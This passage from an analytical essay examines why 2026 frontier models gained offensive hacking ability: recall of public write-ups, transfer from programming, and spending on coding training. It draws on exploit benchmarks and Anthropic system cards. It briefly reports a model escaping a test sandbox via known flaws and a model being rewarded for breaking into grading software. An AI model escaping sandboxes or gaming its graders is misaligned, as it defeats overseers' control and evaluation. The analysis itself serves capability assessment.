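A model can also learn how particular programs work. Many attacks depend on how distant parts of a program affect each other, which a human newcomer might need weeks to work out. A model that has seen the code, its documentation and years of discussion about it starts with some of that knowledge. Worked solutions also show what an experienced attacker tries first. Even a modest first idea helps if it raises the success rate far enough above zero for RLVR to begin.

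CyberGym gives some idea of how much a hint helps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks when it had only the code, and in about 9% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. Providing the crash location and the fix helped further. But these hints were in the prompt, and knowledge from pretraining may be less precise or harder for the model to use.

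### Ptacek's argument

The best-known case for stored knowledge is *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a March 2026 essay by Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally. He argues that a leading model, before it is given any task, already contains detailed knowledge of how large bodies of source code fit together and of all the documented bug classes. To find a vulnerability, the model searches the code for matches to known classes and works out whether an attacker's input can reach them. Because the outcome is testable, an agent can keep searching for as long as someone pays for it. Willison (2026) sums this up as a combination of built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

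Ptacek's example is font software. Browsers run it on data from strangers, so exploit developers once had to learn how font libraries arrange memory. This knowledge was valuable but arbitrary, and few people would learn such details to attack anything less prestigious than a browser. He thinks this shortage of expert attention protected routers, printers and hospital systems as much as good engineering did. A model that has learned such details about thousands of programs removes the shortage.

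His evidence comes mainly from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini had Claude Opus 4.6 examine software projects one source file at a time, then ran the model again to check each report. Ptacek says that nearly all the reports held up and that Opus 4.6 had produced 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini used none of the specialised analysis tools Ptacek had expected an agent to need, which suggests that much of the expertise was in the model. But he also made a very large number of attempts, and the model could read the code each time, so the results don't show how much came from stored knowledge and how much from search.

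A researcher whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows agreed that agents would find working attacks almost everywhere, but expected the attacks to be variations on well-documented themes. Much technique has never been written down, the researcher objected, and it was unclear whether agents could reproduce it. Ptacek replied that most exploit development isn't new science and that his own most important findings tended to be the boring ones. The objection can be tested, because if stored knowledge is the main cause of agents' hacking ability, they should be worse at techniques that are poorly documented.

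Ptacek was making a forecast more than a causal argument, and he also credits programming skill and the money spent on training. He predicted a sudden change within months, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a week later. The announcement supports his forecast, but several of the causes he lists could have produced the same result.

### Whether models recall known answers

The strong form is easier to test. Wang and colleagues divided CyberGym's tasks by whether the flaw became public before or after each model's knowledge cutoff.

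| Model | Success on flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Success on flaws disclosed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. If the four models had matched their success rates on the earlier tasks, they would have solved about 37 of the later ones in total. They solved 32, a gap that chance could easily explain. But the later samples are small, and for GPT-4.1 the figures are compatible with an advantage on older flaws of anywhere from zero to about eight percentage points, and eight points would be most of its score.

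A bigger weakness of the design is that every task in this comparison comes with a description of the flaw, so a model that remembers the original report gains little over one that has never seen it. The version without descriptions is a better test of recall. In that version, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of all tasks and on 5 of the 142 later ones (also 3.5%). With only five successes, the true rate for later tasks could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so this is some evidence against recall, but not strong evidence.

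CyberGym also provides little evidence about the models that made the headlines. Anthropic reports a score of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6, far above anything in the table. The newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 already had a cutoff of June 2025, so nobody can repeat the before-and-after-cutoff split for that model. The scores also contain some noise. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) argues that an input can crash the old version of a program but not the fixed one because of a different defect from the one described. Such a success doesn't depend on remembering the target, so it would tend to hide any effect of recall.

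SCONE-bench tests more recent models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals the money in a simulation, so the benchmark scores discovery and exploitation together. Crypto.news reports that ten models between them exploited 207 of the original 405 contracts, or 51%. CyberInsider reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that attackers had hit after March 2025, or 56%. If the models relied mainly on recalling their training data, the second figure should be much lower than the first. The comparison is rough because the two groups of models differ, and stronger models could hide a drop.

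In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reran the benchmark on 12 exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, which was later than the training cutoff of every model they tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. These results don't show how reliably Mythos Preview can exploit a contract, because a contract counted as exploited if any of eight attempts worked. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of four would exploit a given contract 90% of the time under that rule. The dollar figures are a poor measure of skill, since they depend on how much money each contract held, and missing one rich contract can lower a model's total by millions. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit Makina, one of the 12.

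Twelve contracts is a small sample, and Anthropic both ran the test and helped to design it. But a model can't have memorised an attack that happened after its training data ended, so success on all twelve is strong evidence against a theory based on recall.

Recall is an even weaker explanation when nobody had reported the flaws before. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. They confirmed that GPT-4.1 had found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 had found 22, with 4 found by both. Anthropic built a test from crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147. With some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

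The V8 flaws in ExploitBench were public, and write-ups exist for many of them, so a model may have seen them in training. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. ExploitBench rearranges memory between rounds, which stops a model from copying an address out of a write-up, but not from copying the general plan.

Their best evidence is a 2023 flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. In a comment that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, Lee says he had privately discussed the same plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. He adds that the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". Another flaw, from 2024, had no public exploit, and The Decoder cites Lee as saying that human researchers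 had failed to reproduce it for more than a year.

Lee can describe what specialists have published, but not the private datasets in Anthropic's training mix. Even so, recall of known answers looks untenable as the main explanation, though it may have raised some scores. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Because these exercises are old and public, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model recalled the answers or worked them out.

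### What a cutoff date cannot rule out

A flaw can be newer than the model's training cutoff but repeat an older mistake. A smart contract that attackers emptied in January 2026, for example, might contain the same mistake as one emptied in 2022, perhaps because its programmer copied the code. The model would then be recognising a familiar error, but the test would count this as success on unseen material.

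Disclosure dates also do not reliably show what a model saw in training. Wang and colleagues sorted flaws by disclosure date, but a project can publish a fix before anyone publishes the report. The training data may therefore have included fixes for some of the later CyberGym flaws, which would raise the scores after the cutoff and make recall look less important than it was. A cutoff also describes pretraining, and a developer may use newer material in later stages without saying so.

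Cutoff tests show only that a skill carries over to new cases, which is their most serious limit as evidence about causes. A model would pass whether it learned its methods from write-ups or through trial and error against a verifier.

### Whether write-ups teach general methods

Lee and Brumley saw agents draw on familiar patterns and techniques, which gives the weaker form some support. In the more successful runs, agents read the patch, identified which assumption in the code had failed and built up control from there, rather than reproducing known exploits line by line.

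The models' success also depended somewhat on how well the method of attack was documented. Several public models made progress on flaws that cause a program to mistake one type of data for another in WebAssembly, a code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Lee and Brumley describe the route from such a flaw to control of memory inside the sandbox as short and documented. They also say that these flaws involve less code and fewer interacting parts, so the models may have done well because the problems were easier.

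External testers found a similar pattern when they asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox. According to Anthropic, it was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, it found no new exploit. The objection in Ptacek's essay would predict this result, but so would almost any theory, since new exploits against a well-defended target are difficult for everyone.

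Lee's example seems to count against the weaker form, because the model used a technique that nobody had described. A defender of the theory could reply that the technique was new but its components were not. Anthropic reports, for instance, that Mythos Preview attacked FreeBSD's file-sharing server with return-oriented programming, a long-published method of chaining together fragments of a program's own code. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because nearly every exploit draws on published ideas. A real test would vary the training text and hold everything else constant. Studies that filter pretraining data try to do this, as does Cyber-Zero, which trains models on material derived from CTF write-ups.

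The public record contains far more flaws and fixes than complete exploits, so a model that learned mainly from reading it should become good at finding flaws before it becomes good at exploiting them. Epoch AI found roughly this order, with the sharpest jump coming last, in building exploits, which the public record covers least.

### Why ability jumped while the record grew slowly

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many of the intended vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic announced the two models only about two months apart. Nothing in the public record grew tenfold in that time. OSS-Fuzz, for example, found its 13,000 vulnerabilities over about nine years, an average of roughly a tenth of the total each year.

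Maintainers noticed the change too. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the news site LWN.net, wtarreau (2026) says the Linux kernel's security mailing list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year this rose to around ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day, and most of them were correct. More people using AI tools could explain the higher volume, but not the improvement in accuracy.

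The usual reply is that larger models extract more from the same text. This is plausible, since a small model may have room only for common patterns, while a larger one could also retain rare details such as the memory layout of a font library. Lee and Brumley found that larger Anthropic models performed better. Mythos Preview gained control inside the V8 sandbox on nearly three times as many flaws as Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 came just behind Opus 4.7, and Haiku 4.5 did not do so on any.

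However, four models from one company are weak evidence. Opus and Sonnet performed almost equally well despite belonging to different size classes, so most of the pattern comes from Mythos Preview at the top and Haiku at the bottom. The models also differ in their training, and Anthropic has not published their sizes, so the comparison can't show whether Mythos Preview was better because it was larger or because Anthropic trained it differently.

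Another possibility is that models had the knowledge all along and only later learned to use it. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded 7.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, though its stored knowledge was the same in both cases. The timing also fits, because AISI measures its faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models. But extra reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly.

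In both replies, the public record still plays a role, but the change itself comes from model size, training, or how long models reason. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify behind Mythos Preview's general jump in ability to specific advances by its human researchers, but withholds the details. Those advances may have helped the model learn more from the same text, or may have been unrelated to that text.

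## Skill carried over from programming and debugging

Anthropic thinks that general improvements in writing code, reasoning, and working without supervision made Mythos Preview a better hacker. This transfer explanation would account for cyber and software time horizons growing at about the same pace. If it is right, a model trained heavily on programming and never on hacking would still become a good hacker. Anthropic released two models in 2026 that come close to testing this, because it says it kept cyber tasks out of their training.

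### Where fixing a bug and exploiting one part

An attacker does much of the same work as a programmer fixing a bug. Suppose a customer of the online shop complains that she saw a stranger's invoice. A programmer reads the code that serves invoices, suspects a missing check, and confirms it by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. He then adds the check and makes sure customers can still open their own invoices.

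| Stage | Fixing a bug | Finding and exploiting a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Someone reports a fault | Usually nobody has reported anything, so the attacker searches for code that a stranger's input could upset |
| Suspicion | Read the code and guess the cause | The same |
| Test | Run the program and reproduce the fault | The same |
| Diagnosis | Trace the fault to its cause | The same, and work out what the fault lets an outsider do |
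| Result | Change the code so that the fault cannot recur | Build an exploit that turns the fault into unauthorised control or access |

Debugging and hacking differ most after the diagnosis, and how much they differ depends on the flaw. With the shop's missing check, an attacker can get the invoices directly, so the exploit is a few lines of ordinary code. A memory flaw in a browser may only let the attacker crash it, and turning that crash into control of the program means defeating several layers of protection. Programmers rarely practise this, because once they know that a program writes outside its own memory, they fix it. If hacking skill comes from programming, programming skill should carry over well to finding flaws and less well to the last stages of exploiting them.

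Anthropic's method of searching for unknown software flaws has much in common with programming and debugging, and little of it apart from the prompt is specific to security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated container, starting Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and asking Mythos Preview in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, runs the program to test them, adds debugging code where it helps, and writes a report with an input that demonstrates the flaw. To spread the search, the model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws, and each agent starts on a different file.

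Some of the flaws also look like ordinary programming mistakes. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Mythos Preview noticed that a counter could grow until it matched a special value meaning "empty". The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it ever since. Spotting it takes the attention of a good code reviewer, but Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

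### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Their results show a much larger change in exploitation than in discovery. In one test they ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes in the two mildest tiers and one in the middle tier, but took full control of no programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest tiers and a handful in the next two, and took full control of ten programs. On a set of Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several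 hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

These results seem to conflict with the claim that patching and exploiting improve together. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so a model can evidently be good at finding and fixing them yet almost unable to exploit them. The claim could still be true if exploitation needs the same abilities at a higher level, because small gains on each step of a long task can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task.

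But the post offers no way to test this account against Millidge's, in which direct cyber training produced most of the jump. The claim rests on Anthropic's knowledge of its own training, which is good evidence, though a company that has just built a dangerous model also has a reason to prefer the explanation that the danger was a side effect.

The Decoder reported that AISI took a similar view after testing GPT-5.5. AISI saw cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. It tests models but doesn't train them, so it inferred this from the pattern of results. A second company matched Mythos Preview within weeks, which suggests general progress, but this would also happen if both companies had bought similar training environments.

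### Two models trained without cyber tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In the Opus 5 launch post, which Willison quotes, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. The Opus 5 system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, makes the weaker claim that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on such tasks. The cyber chapter of the Opus 4.8 system card contains no statement of either kind.

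The natural comparison is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June to a small group of vetted partners. The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic gave the three models four tests with their safeguards switched off.

Anthropic built the **OSS-Fuzz** test from the Google project of the same name. The model gets an entry point into a fully patched program, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find a memory flaw and take it as far towards an exploit as it can. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. Scores run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, so the test measures discovery and exploitation separately. It is the only one of the four tests in which the model has to find flaws without help.

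For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, ten on each of the 41 V8 flaws. Five of the ten had no extra prompting, and five included automatic reminders to keep going.

The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file, which it can do only by running its own code. The test runs without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic ran five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all.

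Irregular built the CyScenarioBench benchmark to test whether a model can carry out a long operation with branching decisions, errors to recover from, monitoring that reacts to the intruder, and simulated employees. Its scenarios are new and private, so they should not appear in any model's training data. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

To see how far Opus 5 got without deliberate cyber training, one can work out how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 it covered:

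share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench, exploits that ran the attacker's own code | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
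| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz targets is in doubt. Anthropic reports it as 61.5% in the system card for Mythos 5, but the card for Opus 4.8 gives 61.5% as the failure rate, which means a success rate of 38.5%, and the card for Opus 5 agrees. Somebody probably swapped the two numbers. This makes little difference here, because Opus 5 still closes 97% of the gap with the higher figure.

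### The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The most telling comparison in the table is between the two Opus models. Anthropic says it trained neither on cyber tasks, yet in the two months between them, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 in 250 attempts to 131, and full ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's account is right, general improvement can produce a large, sudden gain in exploitation.

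This weakens Millidge's argument that a sharp rise in one skill is a sign that the developer trained for it. Opus 5 passed Mythos Preview on some measures. With reminders, it averaged 10.14 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview, and it caused a crash or worse on 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, against 76.7%. Mythos Preview still produced more finished exploits, with 12 on OSS-Fuzz, against 4 for Opus 5, and 70.8% on Firefox, against 52.4%.

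Some of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 could come from having more published material to learn from, if Opus 4.8's training data ended earlier. By Opus 5's knowledge cutoff in May 2026, Mozilla had long since patched the Firefox flaws and Anthropic had published detailed accounts of Mythos Preview's exploits. The extra material probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Opus 5 also did far better on OSS-Fuzz, where it had to find flaws in patched programs without clues. But Anthropic had chosen entry points there with known crashing inputs, some of which may have been public.

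Anthropic says that Sonnet 5's cyber skill also probably emerged from general capabilities and not from targeted training. The model produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Models that reportedly had no targeted cyber training can therefore differ enormously in hacking skill, and the differences roughly follow how capable they are at other tasks.

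### Whether exploitation really carried over less than discovery

Anthropic interprets the results as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. One would expect this gap if programming teaches the stages of hacking that overlap with debugging but not the last stage, exploitation. A program can check a crash and a finished exploit about equally well, so ease of checking cannot by itself explain why Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at one skill and not the other. A supporter of direct training could reply that the theory predicts this gap, since a verifier for exploits helps only a model that trains against it.

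The figures support a difference, but a less clear-cut one than "99% against 31%" suggests. On discovery, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80% on OSS-Fuzz, which may be close to a ceiling. If the remaining targets are very hard for any model, the test can't separate strong bug finders. The exploit comparison relies on a small sample, with 4 complete exploits for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5. If the targets are independent, these counts are compatible with Opus 5 having an exploit rate anywhere from about 7% of Mythos 5's to almost equal to it.

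The Firefox test doesn't measure skill at finding vulnerabilities, because the model is given the crashes at the start. Anthropic nevertheless cites the test's partial scores as a sign of that skill. A partial score means that the model gained control of a processor register, which is an early stage of exploitation. Together, the partial and full scores show that Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 through this early stage but then fell behind.

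| Test | Partial measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed, partial measure | Gap closed, complete exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Any crash or better | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% | 31% |
| ExploitBench | Average capabilities shown, with reminders | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% | 75% |
| Firefox 147 | Register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% | 55% |

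Part of this pattern comes from how errors compound over multiple stages. Suppose three models get each stage of a task right 60%, 90% and 95% of the time. On a one-stage task, the middle model closes 86% of the gap between the other two. On a ten-stage task, the models' success rates are 0.6%, 35% and 60%, so the middle model closes only 58% of the gap, even though its accuracy per stage is the same. A model could therefore close less of the gap on complete exploits even if exploitation doesn't draw on a separate skill.

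Still, Opus 5's shortfall on Firefox occurs very near the end of the exploit. After gaining register control, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit 13% of the time, Opus 5 60% and Mythos 5 98%. Whatever made Mythos 5 so reliable at finishing, Opus 5 had much less of it. The 250 attempts are less independent than they look, though, because the model may survey all the crashes and pick the most promising. Many attempts therefore probably target the same few flaws, and knowing how to finish an exploit for one of them could raise the whole score. Similarly, each ExploitBench flaw got ten attempts, so Mythos 5's 33 extra exploits there could come from as few as four flaws.

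Two further results fit the discovery-and-exploitation reading poorly. On ExploitGym, where models also have to exploit known vulnerabilities, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 when each has two hours per task. The model that wrote an exploit also judged whether it used the intended vulnerability, so the counts are somewhat uncertain. CyScenarioBench, which mainly tests planning and recovery over a long operation, has the second-smallest share in the first table. If general gains in autonomy carry over to hacking, they should have helped most on this benchmark. But it has only nine challenges, so the 13-point lead that Mythos 5 kept there amounts to little more than one challenge.

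### Opus 5 on the AISI ranges

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small company networks with weak security.

| Range | Opus 5 (early version) | Mythos 5 (early version) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Solved 8 of 10 | Solved 6 of 10 | Solved 6 of 10 |
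| Doing Life | Furthest step 22 of 23 | Furthest step 21 of 23 | Furthest step 21 of 23 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | Not solved | Solved 3 of 10 |

"Doing Life" resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 got one step further on it than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower" it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview. The three models are probably close, since with ten attempts per model, a difference of eight solves to six could easily be luck.

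A model without deliberate cyber training did no worse here, which is evidence that serious hacking doesn't require such training. The most likely reason for this result is that the ranges test different skills from the Firefox and V8 exercises. AISI fills the ranges with weaknesses that are common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these, remember what it has learned and keep going, but it rarely has to turn a memory flaw into control of a well-defended program. A system administrator does similar work when tracing a fault across several servers. If this explanation is right, general training carried over almost completely to this type of attack but only partly to writing browser exploits.

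CyScenarioBench counts against that account, because it also consists of long operations on simulated networks and Opus 5 trailed there. But Irregular's scenarios respond to the intruder, whereas nobody acts on alarms in AISI's ranges, so Mythos 5's advantage may be in handling resistance. The conflicting results may also be noise, since one evaluation gave each model ten attempts and the other had nine challenges.

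### Why Mythos 5 might be ahead

The gap calculation works as a test of direct training only if Mythos 5 received cyber training and was otherwise like Opus 5. Neither condition has much support. The Mythos 5 system card describes the model's training in general terms, and its discussion of training and cyber ability does not say whether the training included cyber tasks. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, yet that model scored far above Opus 5 on finished Firefox exploits.

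Taken literally, the April denial means that Mythos Preview became better than Opus 5 at finishing exploits without explicit cyber training, so avoiding such training can't be what held Opus 5 back. But "did not explicitly train" may also be compatible with some cyber tasks in the training mix, in which case the claim is weaker than it seems. The wording of the Opus 5 launch post slightly supports this second reading, because a developer has little reason to announce that it avoided something it never does. However, Anthropic could also have meant only that it had considered adding such training and decided against it.

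Model size is the obvious rival explanation. Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture and training methods among the undisclosed facts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the model at half the price of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Opus 5 may therefore be smaller, as cheaper models often are, though prices also reflect competition and efficiency. A larger model might retain more of the obscure detail needed for the last stages of an exploit.

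In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi allows for both causes. He thinks most tasks don't need a model as large as Mythos, and that Opus 5 can't string many exploits together partly because Anthropic avoided cyber training. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much each cause contributes.

Programming ability, at least as benchmarks measure it, does not explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in hacking. Anthropic says Opus 5 set a new record on Frontier-Bench, one of its coding evaluations, but remained behind Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. If exploitation followed directly from coding skill, a model that codes at this level should exploit flaws about as well as Mythos 5. This is the best evidence in the comparison that exploitation takes more than coding skill. It isn't decisive, because coding benchmarks mostly reward working features and repairs, and a model could do well on them without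 being able to reason precisely about a program's memory.

The difference has also lasted. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic had earlier tried something closer to the reverse experiment. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also described the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. If programming skill brings hacking skill with it, it should have been hard to improve the first while limiting the second.

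The results are mixed. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, so performance stayed level while programming improved. (Anthropic first reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and revised the figure when it launched Opus 4.7, because it had updated its test setup.) Opus 4.8 reached 78.8%, within about five points of Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 built a working exploit in 1.2% of attempts, but Opus 4.6 had barely built any either, so there was little exploitation skill for Anthropic to remove. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 roughly equal to Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 on three targets and Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6.

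Opus 4.7's CyberGym score stayed flat while its programming improved, which is some evidence that a developer can at least partly separate hacking skill from programming skill. But Anthropic's effort may have had little to do with the flat score. "Experimented" may describe a small intervention, and Anthropic has not explained its method. It also has not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort, which might have scored 80% on CyberGym or the same 73%.

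From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the share of Firefox attempts that reached at least register control rose from 35.2% to 68.8%, and the average ExploitBench score, with reminders, rose from 3.66 to 5.45. Anthropic may have stopped suppressing the skill, or Opus 4.8 may simply have been a better model; these results don't show which.

### What "not deliberately" leaves open

How much the Opus 5 results reveal about transfer depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Its launch post refers to cyber tasks in general, while SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. Willison writes, more narrowly still, that Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5 to exploit vulnerabilities. Under either of the narrower descriptions, Anthropic could still have trained the model to find and repair flaws.

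If Opus 5 practised reviewing code for security mistakes, its near-perfect match with Mythos 5 on discovery would be a result of direct training, and the contrast with exploitation would show only that the model was better at what it had practised. Anthropic's policy makes this more plausible, because it allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, as a core part of developing secure software. A company that treats bug finding as ordinary programming might well include it in coding training too. But the launch post, read plainly, rules this out, and there is no direct evidence that Anthropic did it.

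A model could also have gained hacking skill from training data written by other models. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models in the training mix for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but doesn't name the models that produced it. If a Mythos model wrote some of Opus 5's programming examples, Opus 5 might have picked up habits that help with security, such as checking how untrusted input reaches each line of code. Those habits could remain in the examples even if Anthropic removed every one that mentioned an attack. Opus 5's scores would then overstate what programming practice achieves alone, because the model would have learned partly from a stronger hacker.

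Ordinary programming data contains security work because projects fix vulnerabilities every day. A training environment built from real repairs will include memory errors and missing permission checks unless someone filters them out. Anthropic would probably not call this deliberate cyber training, but it teaches most of the stages that come before an exploit. A model can also practise hacking by accident if a flawed coding environment rewards it for breaking into the grading software instead of writing the program.

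## Commercial demand for coding tools

AI companies give their models an enormous amount of programming practice, partly because businesses pay well for tools that write software. This demand may have unintentionally made models better at hacking. On this explanation, customers paid for coding tools, AI companies spent the money on training environments, specialist data and computing time, the models became better programmers, and some of that skill carried over to security. Every step must be true for the explanation to work, and the figures for customer spending are much better than those for the later steps.

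### How much customers pay

Anthropic is the most useful case because it sells mainly to businesses and published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Auditors normally check the annual figures in such a filing but not the half-year ones.

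Only part of this is coding revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, but does not separate the two. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gives $14 billion for the whole company at the same date, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of the total.

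Both figures are unaudited, and a run rate is a projection. Willison explains that companies typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. Coding's real share is probably higher than 18%, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

### What the money buys

AI developers disclose little about their training budgets, so the figures for training environments come from suppliers, investors and press reports. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers in those fields.

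Other figures suggest that the lower estimate is at least plausible for outside suppliers. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Barber and Denain's interviewees said contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Twelve suppliers would cost $48 million a year at $1 million a quarter each, or $432 million at $9 million a quarter each. Anthropic also builds environments in-house, which could account for some of the difference from $1 billion.

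A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to the same interviewees, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, puts the computing cost at about $2,400 per task. At that rate, training on 500,000 tasks would cost another $1.2 billion. Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, because expensive computing is a reason not to economise on tasks. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

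Coding gets a large share of this spending. Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are in higher demand than any other kind, and they believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to turn their private code into training tasks. They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer focused on code. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on training data overall.

Some evidence suggests that this spending raises ability. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from what it did after pretraining, including much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the later training covered much more than code. The connection between coding and hacking is strong for finding flaws but less certain for exploiting them.

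### When the money arrived

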